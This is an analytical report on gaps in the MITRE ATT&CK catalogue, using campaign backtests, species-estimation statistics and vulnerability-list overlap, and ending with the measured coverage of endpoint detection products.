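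MITRE's summary mentions that APT28 exploited a zero-day, CVE-2022-38028, and used stolen credentials to join the network, but the page's list of techniques omits both. The catalogue of the time already covered both, so adding them would bring the total to 20 steps and lower the strict rate to between 5 and 10%.

### The combined result

| | SolarWinds | Neighbour's Wi-Fi | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
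| ATT&CK version used | 8 | 10 | |
| Entries on MITRE's page | 71 | 18 | 89 |
| Confirmed without an entry of their own | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Probably without one | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Strict step rate | 6 to 11% | 6 to 11% | 6 to 11% |
| Without even a broader entry | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lenient step rate | 3% | 0% | 2% |

The close agreement between the two campaigns is due to chance. One more confirmed gap in the Wi-Fi intrusion would have doubled the lower end of its range. A conventional confidence interval would be misleading because it assumes a random sample, and these two campaigns weren't chosen at random.

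On the strict reading, both campaigns contained at least one unlisted step, so the intrusion rate is 100%. Adding GTG-1002, the AI-run espionage campaign of 2025, would make it three out of three. We can infer very little about other intrusions from these three, which are well known because the attackers did something unusual.

The intrusion rate also rises with the number of steps recorded. For the same operation, Microsoft's list has ten steps and MITRE's has 71. If each step had a 2% chance of being missing from the catalogue, independently of the others, the chance of at least one gap would be 18% for Microsoft's list and 76% for MITRE's. Intrusion rates for different years or groups of attackers are therefore comparable only if the reports are about equally detailed.

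"Intrusion" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a whole campaign or the compromise of one organisation. MITRE treats SolarWinds as one campaign, but the infected update reached thousands of organisations. CyOTE notes that few victims saw any further activity after the first infection. If 100 of 18,000 affected organisations had faced forged tokens or some other unlisted step, the share of intrusions with an unlisted step would be 0.6% counted by organisation and 100% counted by campaign. Defenders assessing the risk to their own organisation need the share by organisation, which the campaign pages don't provide.

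### Login prompts and pasted commands

Two other methods are easier to follow one at a time than through a whole campaign, because several groups took them up.

The first technique exploits the prompts that ask a user to approve a login on their phone. An attacker who already has the password tries to log in repeatedly, sending a new prompt each time, until the user gives in or approves one by mistake. Jenkins, Hawley and colleagues (2021) reported this behaviour on 6 December 2021 in *Suspected Russian Activity Targeting Government and Business Entities Around the Globe*, a review of what the SolarWinds hackers had done since that attack. MITRE's *Multi-Factor Authentication Request Generation* (2022) has a creation date of 1 April 2022, and version 11 of the catalogue came out on 25 April. The lag between the report and that release was at least four months, and the lag from first use was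 probably longer, since the report looked back over a year of activity.

ATT&CK had entries for parts of this. Valid Accounts covered the stolen password, and another technique covered intercepting a login code on its way to the user. Neither described getting the user to approve a login they hadn't started, so "no entry" is the more natural verdict for an attack in 2021. The trick had an entry by the time the criminal group Scattered Spider used it in a campaign that ran from June to December 2022. A method that dozens of groups eventually adopt can count as unlisted for only the first few, which is one reason a step rate can be low even when MITRE often adds entries late.

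The second method, ClickFix, gets users to run the attacker's commands themselves. A web page shows a fake error message or a fake test for whether the visitor is human. *ClickFix Attacks*, an alert from the US health department (HHS), describes pages with a message saying they can't display properly until the visitor clicks "Fix It" and follows instructions to paste a line of text into a Windows command box. That line downloads malware. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) explains that the attack can get past automated defences because a person starts the command. It can also avoid the browser's warnings about dangerous downloads.

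Security companies were describing ClickFix by the middle of 2024. MITRE's *User Execution* (2025) lists 18 March 2025 as the creation date of the sub-technique that covers it, Malicious Copy and Paste. Red Canary's *Malicious Copy and Paste* confirms that the sub-technique joined the catalogue that April, roughly ten months or more after those first descriptions. Until then, anyone classifying a ClickFix intrusion could use only the parent technique, User Execution, which covers any attack that needs the victim to open or run something.

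| Method | In use by | Entry created | Verdict before the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged SAML tokens | 2020 | 17 December 2020 | No entry |
| Repeated login prompts | 2021 | 1 April 2022 | No entry |
| Break-in through a neighbour's Wi-Fi | February 2022 | 25 February 2025 | Broader entry only |
| ClickFix | Mid-2024 | 18 March 2025 | Broader entry only |

All four are gaps on the strict reading, and two are gaps on the lenient one. They also show that how late MITRE adds a method has little to do with how widespread it is. MITRE's page on ClickFix links it to state-backed groups from North Korea and Iran and to ordinary password-stealing malware, yet MITRE created the entry most of a year after the first reports of attacks. Forging tokens takes far more skill, and MITRE left the method out for three years after researchers described it, then added it four days after FireEye disclosed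 real attacks.

### Ordinary intrusions

Most victims never face a technique that is missing from the catalogue of the time. In a month-long intrusion that MITRE lists as campaign C0018, the attackers got in through an exposed server, used open-source tools, and finally ran AvosLocker ransomware on the victim's network. ATT&CK had entries for every step in that summary before AvosLocker existed, though a more detailed account might still reveal a sub-technique that was missing.

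In C0015, another ransomware case, the intrusion took five days. Researchers thought the attackers were probably following a widely circulated playbook from the Conti gang, partly because of the mistakes they made. Attackers who follow a leaked manual will mostly use methods that defenders can read about in it. Spies sometimes rely on public material too. The 2019 campaign that MITRE lists as Frankenstein was named for the attackers' habit of stitching together unrelated open-source components.

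Mandiant's review of its 2025 investigations supports the same view on a larger scale. It attributes most successful intrusions to human and systemic failures, such as weak checks on who is logging in, rather than to brilliant new methods. This judgement deserves some weight because Mandiant sees a great many cases, but it isn't a count of catalogued techniques. An intrusion can also result from human failure and still use an unlisted technique, as when a user fell for ClickFix in the autumn of 2024, when the catalogue did not list that sub-technique. Likewise, the zero-days at the top of Mandiant's list of exploited flaws may have opened intrusions that were otherwise routine.

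The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion about attacks that use AI. According to CyberScoop, the agency said on 24 November 2026 that such attacks had increased markedly since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency found their methods faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and thought good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

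"Not novel" probably matches the lenient reading. An agency that reviews hundreds of incidents will call an attack familiar if it resembles earlier ones, and won't check whether each detail had its own ATT&CK entry at the time. The statement is therefore good evidence that few AI-assisted attacks fall outside the catalogue altogether, but weaker evidence about sub-techniques, where most of the gaps in the two campaigns were.

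### Why famous cases overstate the rate

Intrusions usually become famous because they were large or because the attackers did something surprising, so a backtest of famous cases will overrepresent the unlisted techniques it is meant to measure. If five intrusions in 100 resembled SolarWinds and each contained an unlisted step, while the other 95 resembled C0018 and contained none, the intrusion rate would be 5%, but a researcher who read only about the famous ones would estimate it at 100%.

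A random draw from MITRE's campaign pages would reduce this problem but not remove it. An older edition of the index lists 30 campaigns and describes only two, C0015 and C0018, as ransomware intrusions. Most of the others are espionage or attacks on industrial systems. Ransomware makes up much more than a fifteenth of incident responders' cases, so the results would need reweighting before they could describe a typical year. Step 1 could also start from a different list, such as all the cases an incident response firm handled in a given month, if a firm were willing to share them.

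Famous cases also cause a subtler bias, because MITRE writes entries from them. It created the SAML entry within days of the SolarWinds disclosure, and it cites Volexity's report on the same operation in the Clear Mailbox Data entry. The page about the Wi-Fi campaign and the Wi-Fi Networks entry have the same creation date. In each case, the backtest compares an intrusion with an entry that MITRE based at least partly on that intrusion, so it is bound to find a gap. An obscure intrusion with equally unusual techniques might never lead to an entry, and a backtest on MITRE's pages would then count all of that intrusion's techniques as listed.

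### Why the campaign pages understate it

Every step on an ATT&CK campaign page has a technique number. If ATT&CK still has no entry for something the attackers did, the page either omits that step or lists it under the nearest broader entry. The backtest can therefore find only gaps that MITRE later filled. If MITRE had decided in December 2020 that forged tokens were just a variation of Use Alternate Authentication Material, the backtest would find one fewer gap in the SolarWinds intrusion, even though the attackers had stolen email in the same way.

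The AI agent's choice of each next step in GTG-1002 disappeared from MITRE's list in this way. ClickFix is an example of the other outcome. MITRE defines Malicious Copy and Paste as getting a user to paste code into a program that runs commands. Its examples include Kali365, which shows victims a login code and asks them to paste it to complete a sign-in. A login code isn't a command, so a strict coder might call this a different method, but it looks fully listed in MITRE's data.

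The pages also leave out much ordinary behaviour. MITRE warns that they contain only the techniques that public reports describe. Omitting routine steps makes the denominator too small and raises the step rate, as the two omissions in the Wi-Fi campaign did, while omitting steps that the catalogue didn't list lowers it. The pages can't show which effect is larger.

The understatement is greatest for recent campaigns, because MITRE has had less time to add the techniques its catalogue lacked. For SolarWinds, it has had almost six years. MITRE introduced campaigns only in October 2022, according to its release notes, so it wrote the SolarWinds page with more than two years of hindsight and has kept updating the page's labels since. A backtest run today would probably find fewer missing techniques for a campaign from 2025 than for an equally inventive one from 2020, but that would not mean the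 catalogue had improved.

The best remedy is to code from the original reports, using mappings from the time of the intrusion as a guide. For the SolarWinds hackers, CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Detecting APT Activity from known TTPs* mapped what incident responders had seen to version 8 of ATT&CK, and warned that neither its table nor its diagram was exhaustive. A coder can compare such a table with the reports it draws on. Any behaviour in the reports but missing from the table is either an oversight or a possible gap in the catalogue, whether or not MITRE ever added an entry for it.

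The AI-assisted breach of Mexican government bodies in 2025 and 2026 would be a good next case. MITRE added it as a campaign in version 20, along with a group of techniques that target or use AI, so the breach will look well covered against that version. A fair check would compare each step with the version current when it happened, such as version 18 for steps between 28 October 2025 and 27 April 2026. Any step that MITRE files under one of the nine Enterprise techniques new in version 20 was unlisted on the strict reading when it happened, because none of those nine replaced an older entry. If the AI also did something that still has no entry, it can be found only in the original reports.

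## Turning the counts into an estimate of what is missing

A backtest gives the share of attack steps that used unlisted methods, but a firm planning its defences would rather know how likely an intrusion is to include at least one such method. A short formula converts the first figure into the second. Estimating how many methods nobody has recorded is harder. Ecologists have the same problem with unrecorded species, and some of their estimators also work for attacks, though less reliably.

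### From steps to intrusions

Let p be the step rate and k the number of steps in an intrusion, so that each step has a chance of 1 − p of being listed. If the steps are independent, the chance that the catalogue lists all k of them is (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one unlisted step is the remainder:

intrusion rate = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In Anthropic's study of banned users, the median number of techniques per account was 16. If an intrusion has 16 steps and the step rate is 1%, the chance that all 16 are listed is 0.99^16, or 85%, so the intrusion rate is 15%. The table also includes lengths of 8, 13 and 30 steps. The invented ransomware case has 8 steps, and Anthropic counted 30 techniques for GTG-1002. Thirteen is close to the average of 12.86 that *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024) found in threat reports whose publishers had listed the ATT&CK techniques themselves.

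| Steps in the intrusion | Step rate 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 15% | 34% | 57% |
| 13 | 12% | 23% | 49% | 75% |
| 16 | 15% | 28% | 56% | 81% |
| 30 | 26% | 45% | 79% | 96% |

Even a catalogue that covers 98% of steps would miss at least one step in more than a quarter of 16-step intrusions. The strict step rate of 6 to 11% in the two backtested campaigns would imply missing steps in about 63 to 85% of such intrusions, but those campaigns are famous for unusual methods, so that range is weak evidence about ordinary intrusions.

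The formula can also be used to calculate the step rate from the share of intrusions that contain an unlisted step. If that share were 5% for 16-step intrusions, the step rate would be 1 − 0.95^(1/16), or about 0.3%. A researcher who read a few dozen reports of such intrusions would probably find one or two unlisted steps, or none.

Using an average length for k slightly overstates the intrusion rate when lengths vary. If half of all intrusions have two steps and half have 30, the average is 16. At a step rate of 2%, using that average gives an intrusion rate of 28%, but the true rate is 25%.

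### When a few groups account for most of the gaps

The assumption that techniques appear independently is a much bigger problem than length. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* identifies 425 pairs of techniques that recur together, and the average report contained almost six of these pairs. These techniques are all listed, but unlisted ones probably cluster too, because a group that can work out one new method can often work out another. The SolarWinds hackers, for example, forged both login tokens and web cookies.

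Suppose there are 100 intrusions of 16 steps each, and 16 of the 1,600 steps are unlisted, so the step rate p is 1%. If only a share s of the intrusions come from groups that ever use unlisted methods, the step rate within those intrusions is p/s. The share of all intrusions with at least one unlisted step is then s × [1 − (1 − p/s)^k], where k is the number of steps per intrusion.

| Share of intrusions by groups that use unlisted methods | Step rate in those intrusions | Chance that one of them has a gap | Intrusion rate overall |
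|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 15% | 15% |
| 50% | 2% | 28% | 14% |
| 20% | 5% | 56% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% | 97% | 5% |
| 2% | 50% | nearly 100% | 2% |

Moderate clustering hardly changes the result, but extreme clustering cuts it to a seventh. For intrusions of equal length, the intrusion rate lies between p and k × p, here 1% and 16%. The formula that assumes independence gives 15%, which is close to the upper bound.

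The average can also mislead an individual organisation. In the row where the overall rate is 5%, an embassy that only skilled spies attack should expect nearly every intrusion to include a technique missing from the catalogue, while a dental practice that those spies ignore should expect no such intrusions.

### The chance that the next method is new

If MITRE added every unlisted method that a backtest found, attackers would still sometimes use methods that were not in the catalogue. The Good–Turing estimator gives the chance of that.

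Suppose a coder works through 50 intrusions of 16 steps each, 800 steps in all, and finds 16 steps without an entry of their own, a step rate of 2%. Those 16 steps use 12 different methods. Eight of the methods appear once and four appear twice.

Now take one step out of the sample, pretend that the coder never saw it, and check whether its method appears anywhere else in the sample or in the catalogue. Do this for each of the 800 steps in turn. The answer is no for exactly eight of them, the steps whose unlisted method appears only once. In 8 of 800 trials, or 1%, the removed step would have been a surprise even to somebody who had studied all the others. That is a fair estimate of the chance that the next step will be a surprise too. In general,

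chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f1 / n

where f1 is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of observations. Here f1 counts only unlisted methods, because a listed method is no surprise to a defender even if it has not appeared in the sample.

In this example, adding all 12 methods to the catalogue would halve the step rate from 2% to 1%. With 16 independent steps, it would cut the intrusion rate from 28% to 15%. If each of the 12 methods had appeared several times, the estimate would have been zero, and adding them would have brought the step rate close to zero.

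The estimate rests on a count of only eight, and a standard approximation puts its 95% interval at roughly zero to 2%. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) derives the largest average error the method can have, but that result depends on the number of possible kinds, which nobody knows for attack methods.

The same estimate can be made with whole intrusions instead of steps, which avoids assuming that steps are independent. The researcher removes one intrusion at a time and checks whether it contains an unlisted method that none of the others do. If the eight once-seen methods come from eight different intrusions, the chance that the next intrusion brings something new is 8/50, or 16%. If they all come from two intrusions, it is 2/50, or 4%. Readers can make this calculation if the researcher publishes which intrusion each unlisted step belongs to.

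### How many methods remain unseen

Good–Turing gives the probability of a surprise, not the number of methods that could cause one. A 1% chance could come from eight methods that attackers use occasionally or from 800 that they hardly ever use. Anne Chao's Chao1 estimator gives a minimum for the number.

It starts from a simplified case in which every unlisted method is equally common and appears λ times in an average sample. By the standard formula for rare events, the chance that a given method appears zero times, once or twice is e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. The number of methods seen once, f1, should therefore be λ times the number never seen, f0. Likewise, the number seen twice, f2, should be λ/2 times the number seen once. Combining the two to eliminate λ gives

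f0 = f1² / (2 × f2)

With eight methods seen once and four seen twice, λ is 1 and f0 is 64/8, or eight. The coder has found 12 unlisted methods and should expect that at least eight more exist.

The estimate is a minimum because real techniques are not equally common. The rarest are the most likely to be missing from the sample, and there could be hundreds of them with little effect on the number of techniques seen once or twice.

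Chao1 is also very sensitive to individual coding decisions. If the coder decides that one of the methods seen twice was really two different methods, f1 rises to ten, f2 falls to three, and the minimum rises from eight to about 17. A version that statisticians recommend for small samples, f1(f1 − 1) / [2(f2 + 1)], gives about six for the original counts. These estimates are enough to show that some methods are missing, but a range of six to 17 from almost the same data is too wide for planning a budget.

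### Testing software as an ecologist would

The closest precedent comes from software testing. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. If it runs for a week without finding a flaw, its owner wants to know how strongly that suggests there are none. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) proposed treating each input as an animal caught in a forest and each kind of behaviour that the inputs trigger as a species, so that estimators for unseen species apply directly.

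Böhme hypothesized that the rare species already found provide information about those still undiscovered, which is also the reasoning behind Good–Turing and Chao1. To test this, Böhme ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. The test was demanding because AFL chooses new inputs based on what earlier ones revealed rather than sampling at random.

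*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how the method applies even when the fuzzer has found no flaws. An input that exposed a first flaw would count as a new species, so the chance of such an input can't exceed the chance of any new species. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new species therefore gives an upper limit on the remaining risk.

The upper limit covers only inputs of the kind the fuzzer generates. Böhme refers only to species within the fuzzer's search space, so a flaw the fuzzer could never trigger does not affect the estimate. Similarly, an estimate for intrusions would cover only what investigators can detect and choose to report.

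Two further differences make the estimate harder for attacks than for software testing. There is far less data, since MITRE has 61 campaigns, whereas Google's fuzzing service was producing about ten trillion inputs a day when Böhme wrote. Attackers also react to the results, unlike a program under test. If they drop a method because defenders have learned to catch it, their next step comes from a different population from the one the researcher sampled.

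No published study appears to apply any of these estimators to attack techniques. The nearest work counts how often attackers use techniques that are already listed. *How hard can it be?* (2024), for example, uses MITRE's campaign data to calculate how often attackers choose each technique when pursuing a given tactic, and warns that these frequencies don't directly measure the likelihood of an attack in the real world. The frequencies within a tactic add up to 100%, so they leave no probability for unlisted techniques, whereas Good–Turing was designed to estimate that kind of missing probability.

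A researcher also can't just run the estimators on existing ATT&CK data. The reports that *Attackers reveal their arsenal* used as a test set mention 333 of the 594 techniques then in the catalogue. Good–Turing would estimate the chance that the next report mentions one of the other 261, which are all in the catalogue too. A method missing from the catalogue can't appear in the data, because the reports' publishers could choose only from ATT&CK's labels.

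More data of the same kind wouldn't help. In its Sightings Ecosystem project, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense analysed over a million security events labelled with ATT&CK techniques. Machines generated most of the labels, and nobody checked them by hand. A detection tool can label only what its makers taught it to recognise. The estimators need descriptions that someone wrote before looking for a matching technique, so 50 carefully coded reports would be more useful here than the Center's million events.

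### Two lists and their overlap

Capture–recapture estimates a total from two incomplete lists. Suppose someone catches 50 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. A week later they catch 40 fish, and ten have marks. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, then a quarter of the whole pond probably does too, so the pond holds about 200 fish. With n1 fish in the first catch, n2 in the second and m in both, the estimate is n1 × n2 / m. For small numbers, a corrected form due to Chapman works better:

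N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Software engineers have long used the idea to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating each inspector's findings as a catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) reports that the original study by Eick and colleagues covered 13 review sessions, but nobody knew the true number of defects, so the study's estimates could not be checked against it.

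Lists of exploited flaws seem well suited to this method. VulnCheck runs decoy machines with real vulnerable software. Garrity reports that VulnCheck recorded 495 flaws as first exploited in the first half of 2026, and that attackers exploited 61 of them on the decoy machines. Twelve of those 61 are also on CISA's list, so n1 is 61 and m is 12. The estimate still needs the total number of flaws first exploited in that half-year that appear on CISA's list.

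Garrity doesn't give that number, but monthly counts provide a maximum. CISA added 17 flaws in January, according to Hive Pro's *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalog January 2026* (2026). Hive Pro's February and March digests give 28 and 26. SecPod, another security company, counts 75 from April to June, which brings the six-month total to 146.

Some of the 146 flaws don't belong in the calculation, because attackers had exploited them years earlier. For example, in April 2026 CISA added a 2012 flaw in Microsoft's Visual Basic for Applications. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Microsoft had acknowledged attacks on it in July 2012. An old flaw can still belong in the calculation if attackers first exploited it in 2026. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts only 82 flaws for CISA's list in the same half-year. It doesn't explain the difference, but it may have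 left out older flaws.

| Entries on CISA's list from the same group of flaws | Estimated total of exploited flaws | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 146 (every addition in the half-year) | 700 | 390 to 1,010 |
| 103 | 495 | 280 to 710 |
| 82 (Flashpoint's count) | 395 | 230 to 560 |

The top row would mean that VulnCheck, with 495 flaws, had missed about 205, or 29% of the total. The bottom row can't be right, because VulnCheck had already recorded 100 more flaws than that estimate. If fewer than 103 of CISA's entries belong, the method gives a total lower than the number of flaws already known. Anyone could settle how many belong by comparing the two lists, since VulnCheck's is free, but a more accurate count would not make the estimate reliable.

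### Why the overlap misleads

The calculation fails if being on one list makes a flaw more likely or less likely to be on the other, and there are strong reasons to expect both effects here.

Some factors inflate the overlap, which makes the estimated total too small. Attackers try certain flaws on every machine they can reach, so those flaws turn up both on decoys and in reports to CISA. SC Media reports that the agency also buys threat intelligence that includes honeypot detections, so some of its evidence may come from decoys much like VulnCheck's.

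Other effects reduce the overlap between the lists. VulnCheck's decoys are servers on the internet, so they can't attract attacks on phones or desktop programs, and CISA lists many flaws in both. Conversely, attackers broke into decoys running LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, through two flaws that CISA hadn't listed. Flashpoint, which sells a rival list, says CISA tracks only products that the federal government and its partners use. CISA's published criteria don't include that restriction, but Garrity finds a similar pattern in the 2025 data, with CISA's 245 additions covering 99 vendors and VulnCheck's 884 covering 518. When two lists cover different products, the overlap shrinks and the estimated total grows, even if neither list has missed anything in its own area.

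CISA listed 12 of the 61 flaws seen on decoys, or 20%, but this doesn't show which effect is stronger. If all 146 of CISA's additions were among VulnCheck's 495, CISA would list 29% of them, so flaws seen on decoys would be less likely than average to be on its list. If only 82 were, CISA would list 17%, and flaws seen on decoys would be slightly more likely than average to be listed.

Entries that don't belong cause a separate error. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* points out that if one list is complete and only a fraction of the other's entries are correct, the estimate is too high by a factor of one divided by that fraction. The same arithmetic roughly applies here. If a third of the 146 were old flaws, which could never match a new flaw on a decoy, the estimate of 700 would be about one and a half times what it should be.

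This problem affects attack monitoring in general. *The Age of DDoScovery* (2024) compares records of attacks that flood a target with traffic. The targets that the company Netscout recorded overlapped by only 2 to 6% with those of each academic observatory. Each observatory specialised in certain types of attack and Netscout did not, so the low overlap does not necessarily mean that an enormous number of attacks went unseen. Among the targets that all four observatories had seen, the overlap was 20%, probably because large attacks are visible from everywhere. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) cites a similar comparison of two paid intelligence services, which shared very few technical indicators for the same 22 attacker groups.

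A larger dataset shows the opposite error. GCVE's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs* combines five lists with 3,135 flaws. Direct observation, mostly on decoys, supports 42% of them, reports support 90%, and both support 32%. Treating observations and reports as two catches gives a total of about 3,700, so the five lists together would be missing only about 570. Yet Flashpoint alone lists more than 7,200 exploited flaws. Flashpoint may accept weaker evidence, but the five lists also copy from each other. GCVE finds that 49% of shared flaws have the same listing date, often because one list mirrors another.

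Such errors don't show in the output. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture–recapture on data where the true total was known. AI agents carried out office tasks while three logs recorded their actions. Theodoro deleted log entries at random and estimated the total from what remained. With exact matching between the logs, the 95% interval contained the true total in about 95% of trials. Theodoro then made entries a fifth more likely to be deleted if they concerned actions that one of the logs could never record. The interval was barely wider than before, but it contained the true total in only 19% of trials. A third list lets a statistician model the dependence between pairs of lists, but the result still rests on an assumption that can't be tested with the data.

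### How often two parties find the same flaw

Studies of vulnerability rediscovery measure a similar overlap between the flaws that different people find. Ozment, in a dissertation that examined the OpenBSD operating system, found strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently sometimes discover the same flaw. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) report in the revised version of *Taking Stock* that 12.7% of the flaws in their data had more than one discoverer. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android. Earlier studies had reported rates of 1 to 9%.

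*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on language models and software flaws, cites an estimate that other people find about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. At that rate, others would find about six of a spy agency's 100 secret flaws in the first year and about 25 within five years. The 5.7% is a yearly chance, so it isn't directly comparable with a rate calculated as a share of a whole dataset.

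A low rediscovery rate suggests a large pool of flaws. If one team finds 100 flaws, another finds 200, and 13 are in both sets, the estimated total is about 1,500. The true number is probably higher, since researchers tend to look at the same popular products with the same tools. But the recorded overlap may be too small, which would make the estimate too high. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure, and others have little reason to report a flaw once the vendor has fixed it.

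Publishing a flaw in a catalogue therefore removes only a small part of what attackers might use. *SoK* describes it as an open question whether finding flaws eventually uses them up. AI complicates the estimate further because attackers and defenders who search with similar models may find more of the same flaws, which would raise the overlap without making the pool of flaws any smaller.

### Which way each error pushes

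The table lists the main sources of error in these estimates and the likely direction of each.

| Source of error | What it does to the data | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected intrusions | Methods that escape notice never enter the sample | Step rate, intrusion rate and unseen methods too low |
| Unpublished intrusions | Routine cases stay private more often than surprising ones | Step and intrusion rates too high |
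| Unpublished methods | Investigators keep some new methods to themselves | Unseen methods too low |
| Analysts who force a match to an existing entry | New methods disappear from the count | All rates, Good–Turing and Chao1 too low |
| Analysts who describe one method in two ways | One method seen twice becomes two seen once | Good–Turing and Chao1 too high |
| Several reports on one intrusion | A method used once seems to recur | Good–Turing and Chao1 too low |
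| Catalogues that draw on the same reports | Lists overlap too much | Capture–recapture too low |
| Catalogues with different entry criteria | Lists overlap too little | Capture–recapture usually too high |

Forced matches distort the estimators more than they distort the step rate. In the example with 800 steps, suppose the analyst had forced four of the eight once-seen methods into existing entries. The step rate would fall by a quarter, from 2% to 1.5%. The Good–Turing estimate would fall by half, from 1% to 0.5%, and the Chao1 estimate by three quarters, from eight methods to two. A method that appears only once is also the easiest to mistake for a variant of an existing entry, so forced matches probably fall mostly on the once-seen methods, which both estimators rely on heavily.

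Duplicate reports are easier to deal with, because each intrusion can be counted once however many reports describe it. Several companies wrote about SolarWinds, for example, and a coder who treated each report as a separate intrusion would record forged tokens several times. The technique would then drop out of f1, and the catalogue would look more complete than it is.

There is no such remedy for undetected intrusions. *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2022), which uses MITRE's data on 115 groups and 484 pieces of malware, acknowledges that attackers may have used other techniques that nobody detected. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense warns that an apparent change in attackers' habits may only reflect a change in what defenders can spot. A researcher can at least show how much the answer depends on this. If investigators miss a share u of intrusions, and the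 step rate is p1 in the intrusions they find and p2 in those they miss, the overall step rate for intrusions of equal length is

(1 − u) × p1 + u × p2

If the measured rate is 2% and 30% of intrusions are missed, the true step rate is 2.9% when the missed intrusions have a rate of 5%, and 7.4% when they have a rate of 20%. Nobody can directly observe the rate in missed intrusions (p2), so a published estimate should give the result for several values of it.

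## What a missing technique costs a defender who relies on the catalogue

A firm that plans its defences around ATT&CK can miss an attacker's step because the catalogue has no entry for it (a catalogue gap) or because the firm has done nothing about a listed technique (a defence gap). The step rate counts only catalogue gaps. Defence gaps are often much larger, and a firm can measure them without knowing about unlisted techniques.

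### What detection products look for

Many firms leave detection to software that monitors laptops and servers and raises an alert when activity matches a rule. Vendors label most of these rules with ATT&CK techniques and advertise the share of the catalogue they cover. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues asked whether that share is a good measure of security. They took the rules of three commercial products from October 2022 (867 from Carbon Black, 911 from Splunk and 473 from Elastic) and counted how many of the 191 techniques in ATT&CK version 11 had at least one rule. They left out sub-techniques because vendors seldom used them as labels.

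| Product | All rules | Without low-risk rules | Without low- and medium-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 55% | no risk scores | no risk scores |
| Splunk | 52% | 43% | 25% |
| Elastic | 48% | 42% | 26% |

The risk score combines the damage an attack could do with the likelihood that an alert is genuine. Busy analysts look at high-risk alerts first, so they may never read an alert for a technique that has only low-risk rules. Carbon Black scores only the possible damage, and its coverage falls to 46% when only high scores count. Coverage falls to about a quarter in the other two products.

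A firm that bought all three would still have had no rule for 53 techniques, or 28%. Virkud and colleagues read MITRE's description of each one to find out why, and some had more than one reason. Twenty-one seemed to have no effective means of detection. Thirteen are used against systems other than the monitored machines, such as cloud servers, and eight take place on other people's websites, as when an attacker reads about a firm on social media. Only two had no apparent explanation. A vendor could probably cover every technique only by adding rules that raise a great many false alarms.

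A technique may count as covered even if a product has only one rule for it. That rule usually detects only one way of carrying out the technique, and an attacker can often choose another. In each product, 10 to 13% of techniques had a single rule, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, in which attackers run their code through a trusted Windows program.

The vendors also disagree about which technique a rule covers. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as malware or criminal groups, that at least two products named in their rules. The vendors had attached 296 technique labels to these threats and agreed on 37 of them, or 12.5%. They had no label in common for 19 of the threats. Some disagreement is expected, since two rules about the same group may detect different things it does. But the labels also differed for nearly identical rules. Splunk and Elastic each have a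 rule that detects unusual options in nslookup, a tool for looking up internet addresses. Elastic labels this activity as sending commands to malware, and Splunk labels it as stealing data. Both labels are reasonable, but only Splunk's rule would count towards coverage of data theft.

Vendors have since had four years to add rules, so the percentages may well be higher now. The disagreement over labels is harder to fix because entries in ATT&CK itself overlap. Some buyers overlook both problems. A company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its customers took 90% coverage of ATT&CK to mean "90% secure". MITRE's staff said the most common misconception they met was that the catalogue is complete.

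### How much of the catalogue attackers use

A plain percentage counts techniques that attackers hardly ever use as much as common ones. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top ATT&CK Techniques* (2023), with commentary from Tidal Cyber, compared 22 public sources of statistics on techniques. Of the 193 techniques and 401 sub-techniques then in the catalogue, 36% of the techniques and 85% of the sub-techniques appeared in none of the sources.

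Attackers may still have used them. Only 13 of the sources reported sub-techniques, and few had data on what attackers do before they reach a victim's network. Larger collections have since filled many of the gaps. Splunk's *Macro-ATT&CK 2024* combines more than 2,400 observations from 2020 to 2024 and has a figure for almost every technique. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Key Results*, from its Sightings project, covers August 2021 to September 2023 and includes 173 of 201 techniques. Its total of 353 techniques and sub-techniques implies that it includes about 180 of the 424 sub-techniques, or 42%.

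Many techniques are rare, but few are unused. Mandiant publishes the share of its 2025 investigations in which each technique appeared. Its list contains 152 of the 216 techniques in version 18 of the catalogue, and the shares add up to an average of 10.5 techniques per investigation. The 15 most common techniques account for 38% of that total. The 44 techniques that each appeared in at least a tenth of investigations, a fifth of the catalogue, account for 75%. Another 25 techniques each appeared in 0.2% of investigations, which probably means one investigation each.

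Use looks even more concentrated in the Center's data, where the top 15 techniques make up 82% of 1.6 million sightings. But Mandiant counts a technique once per investigation, however often the attacker used it, whereas the Center counts security events, and one infected machine can produce many of them. The two sources also differ on which techniques are common. Process Injection is eighth on the Center's list, but Mandiant found it in only 1.0% of investigations. Spreading malware on USB sticks and similar devices is twelfth on the list, but Mandiant found it in only 0.5%.

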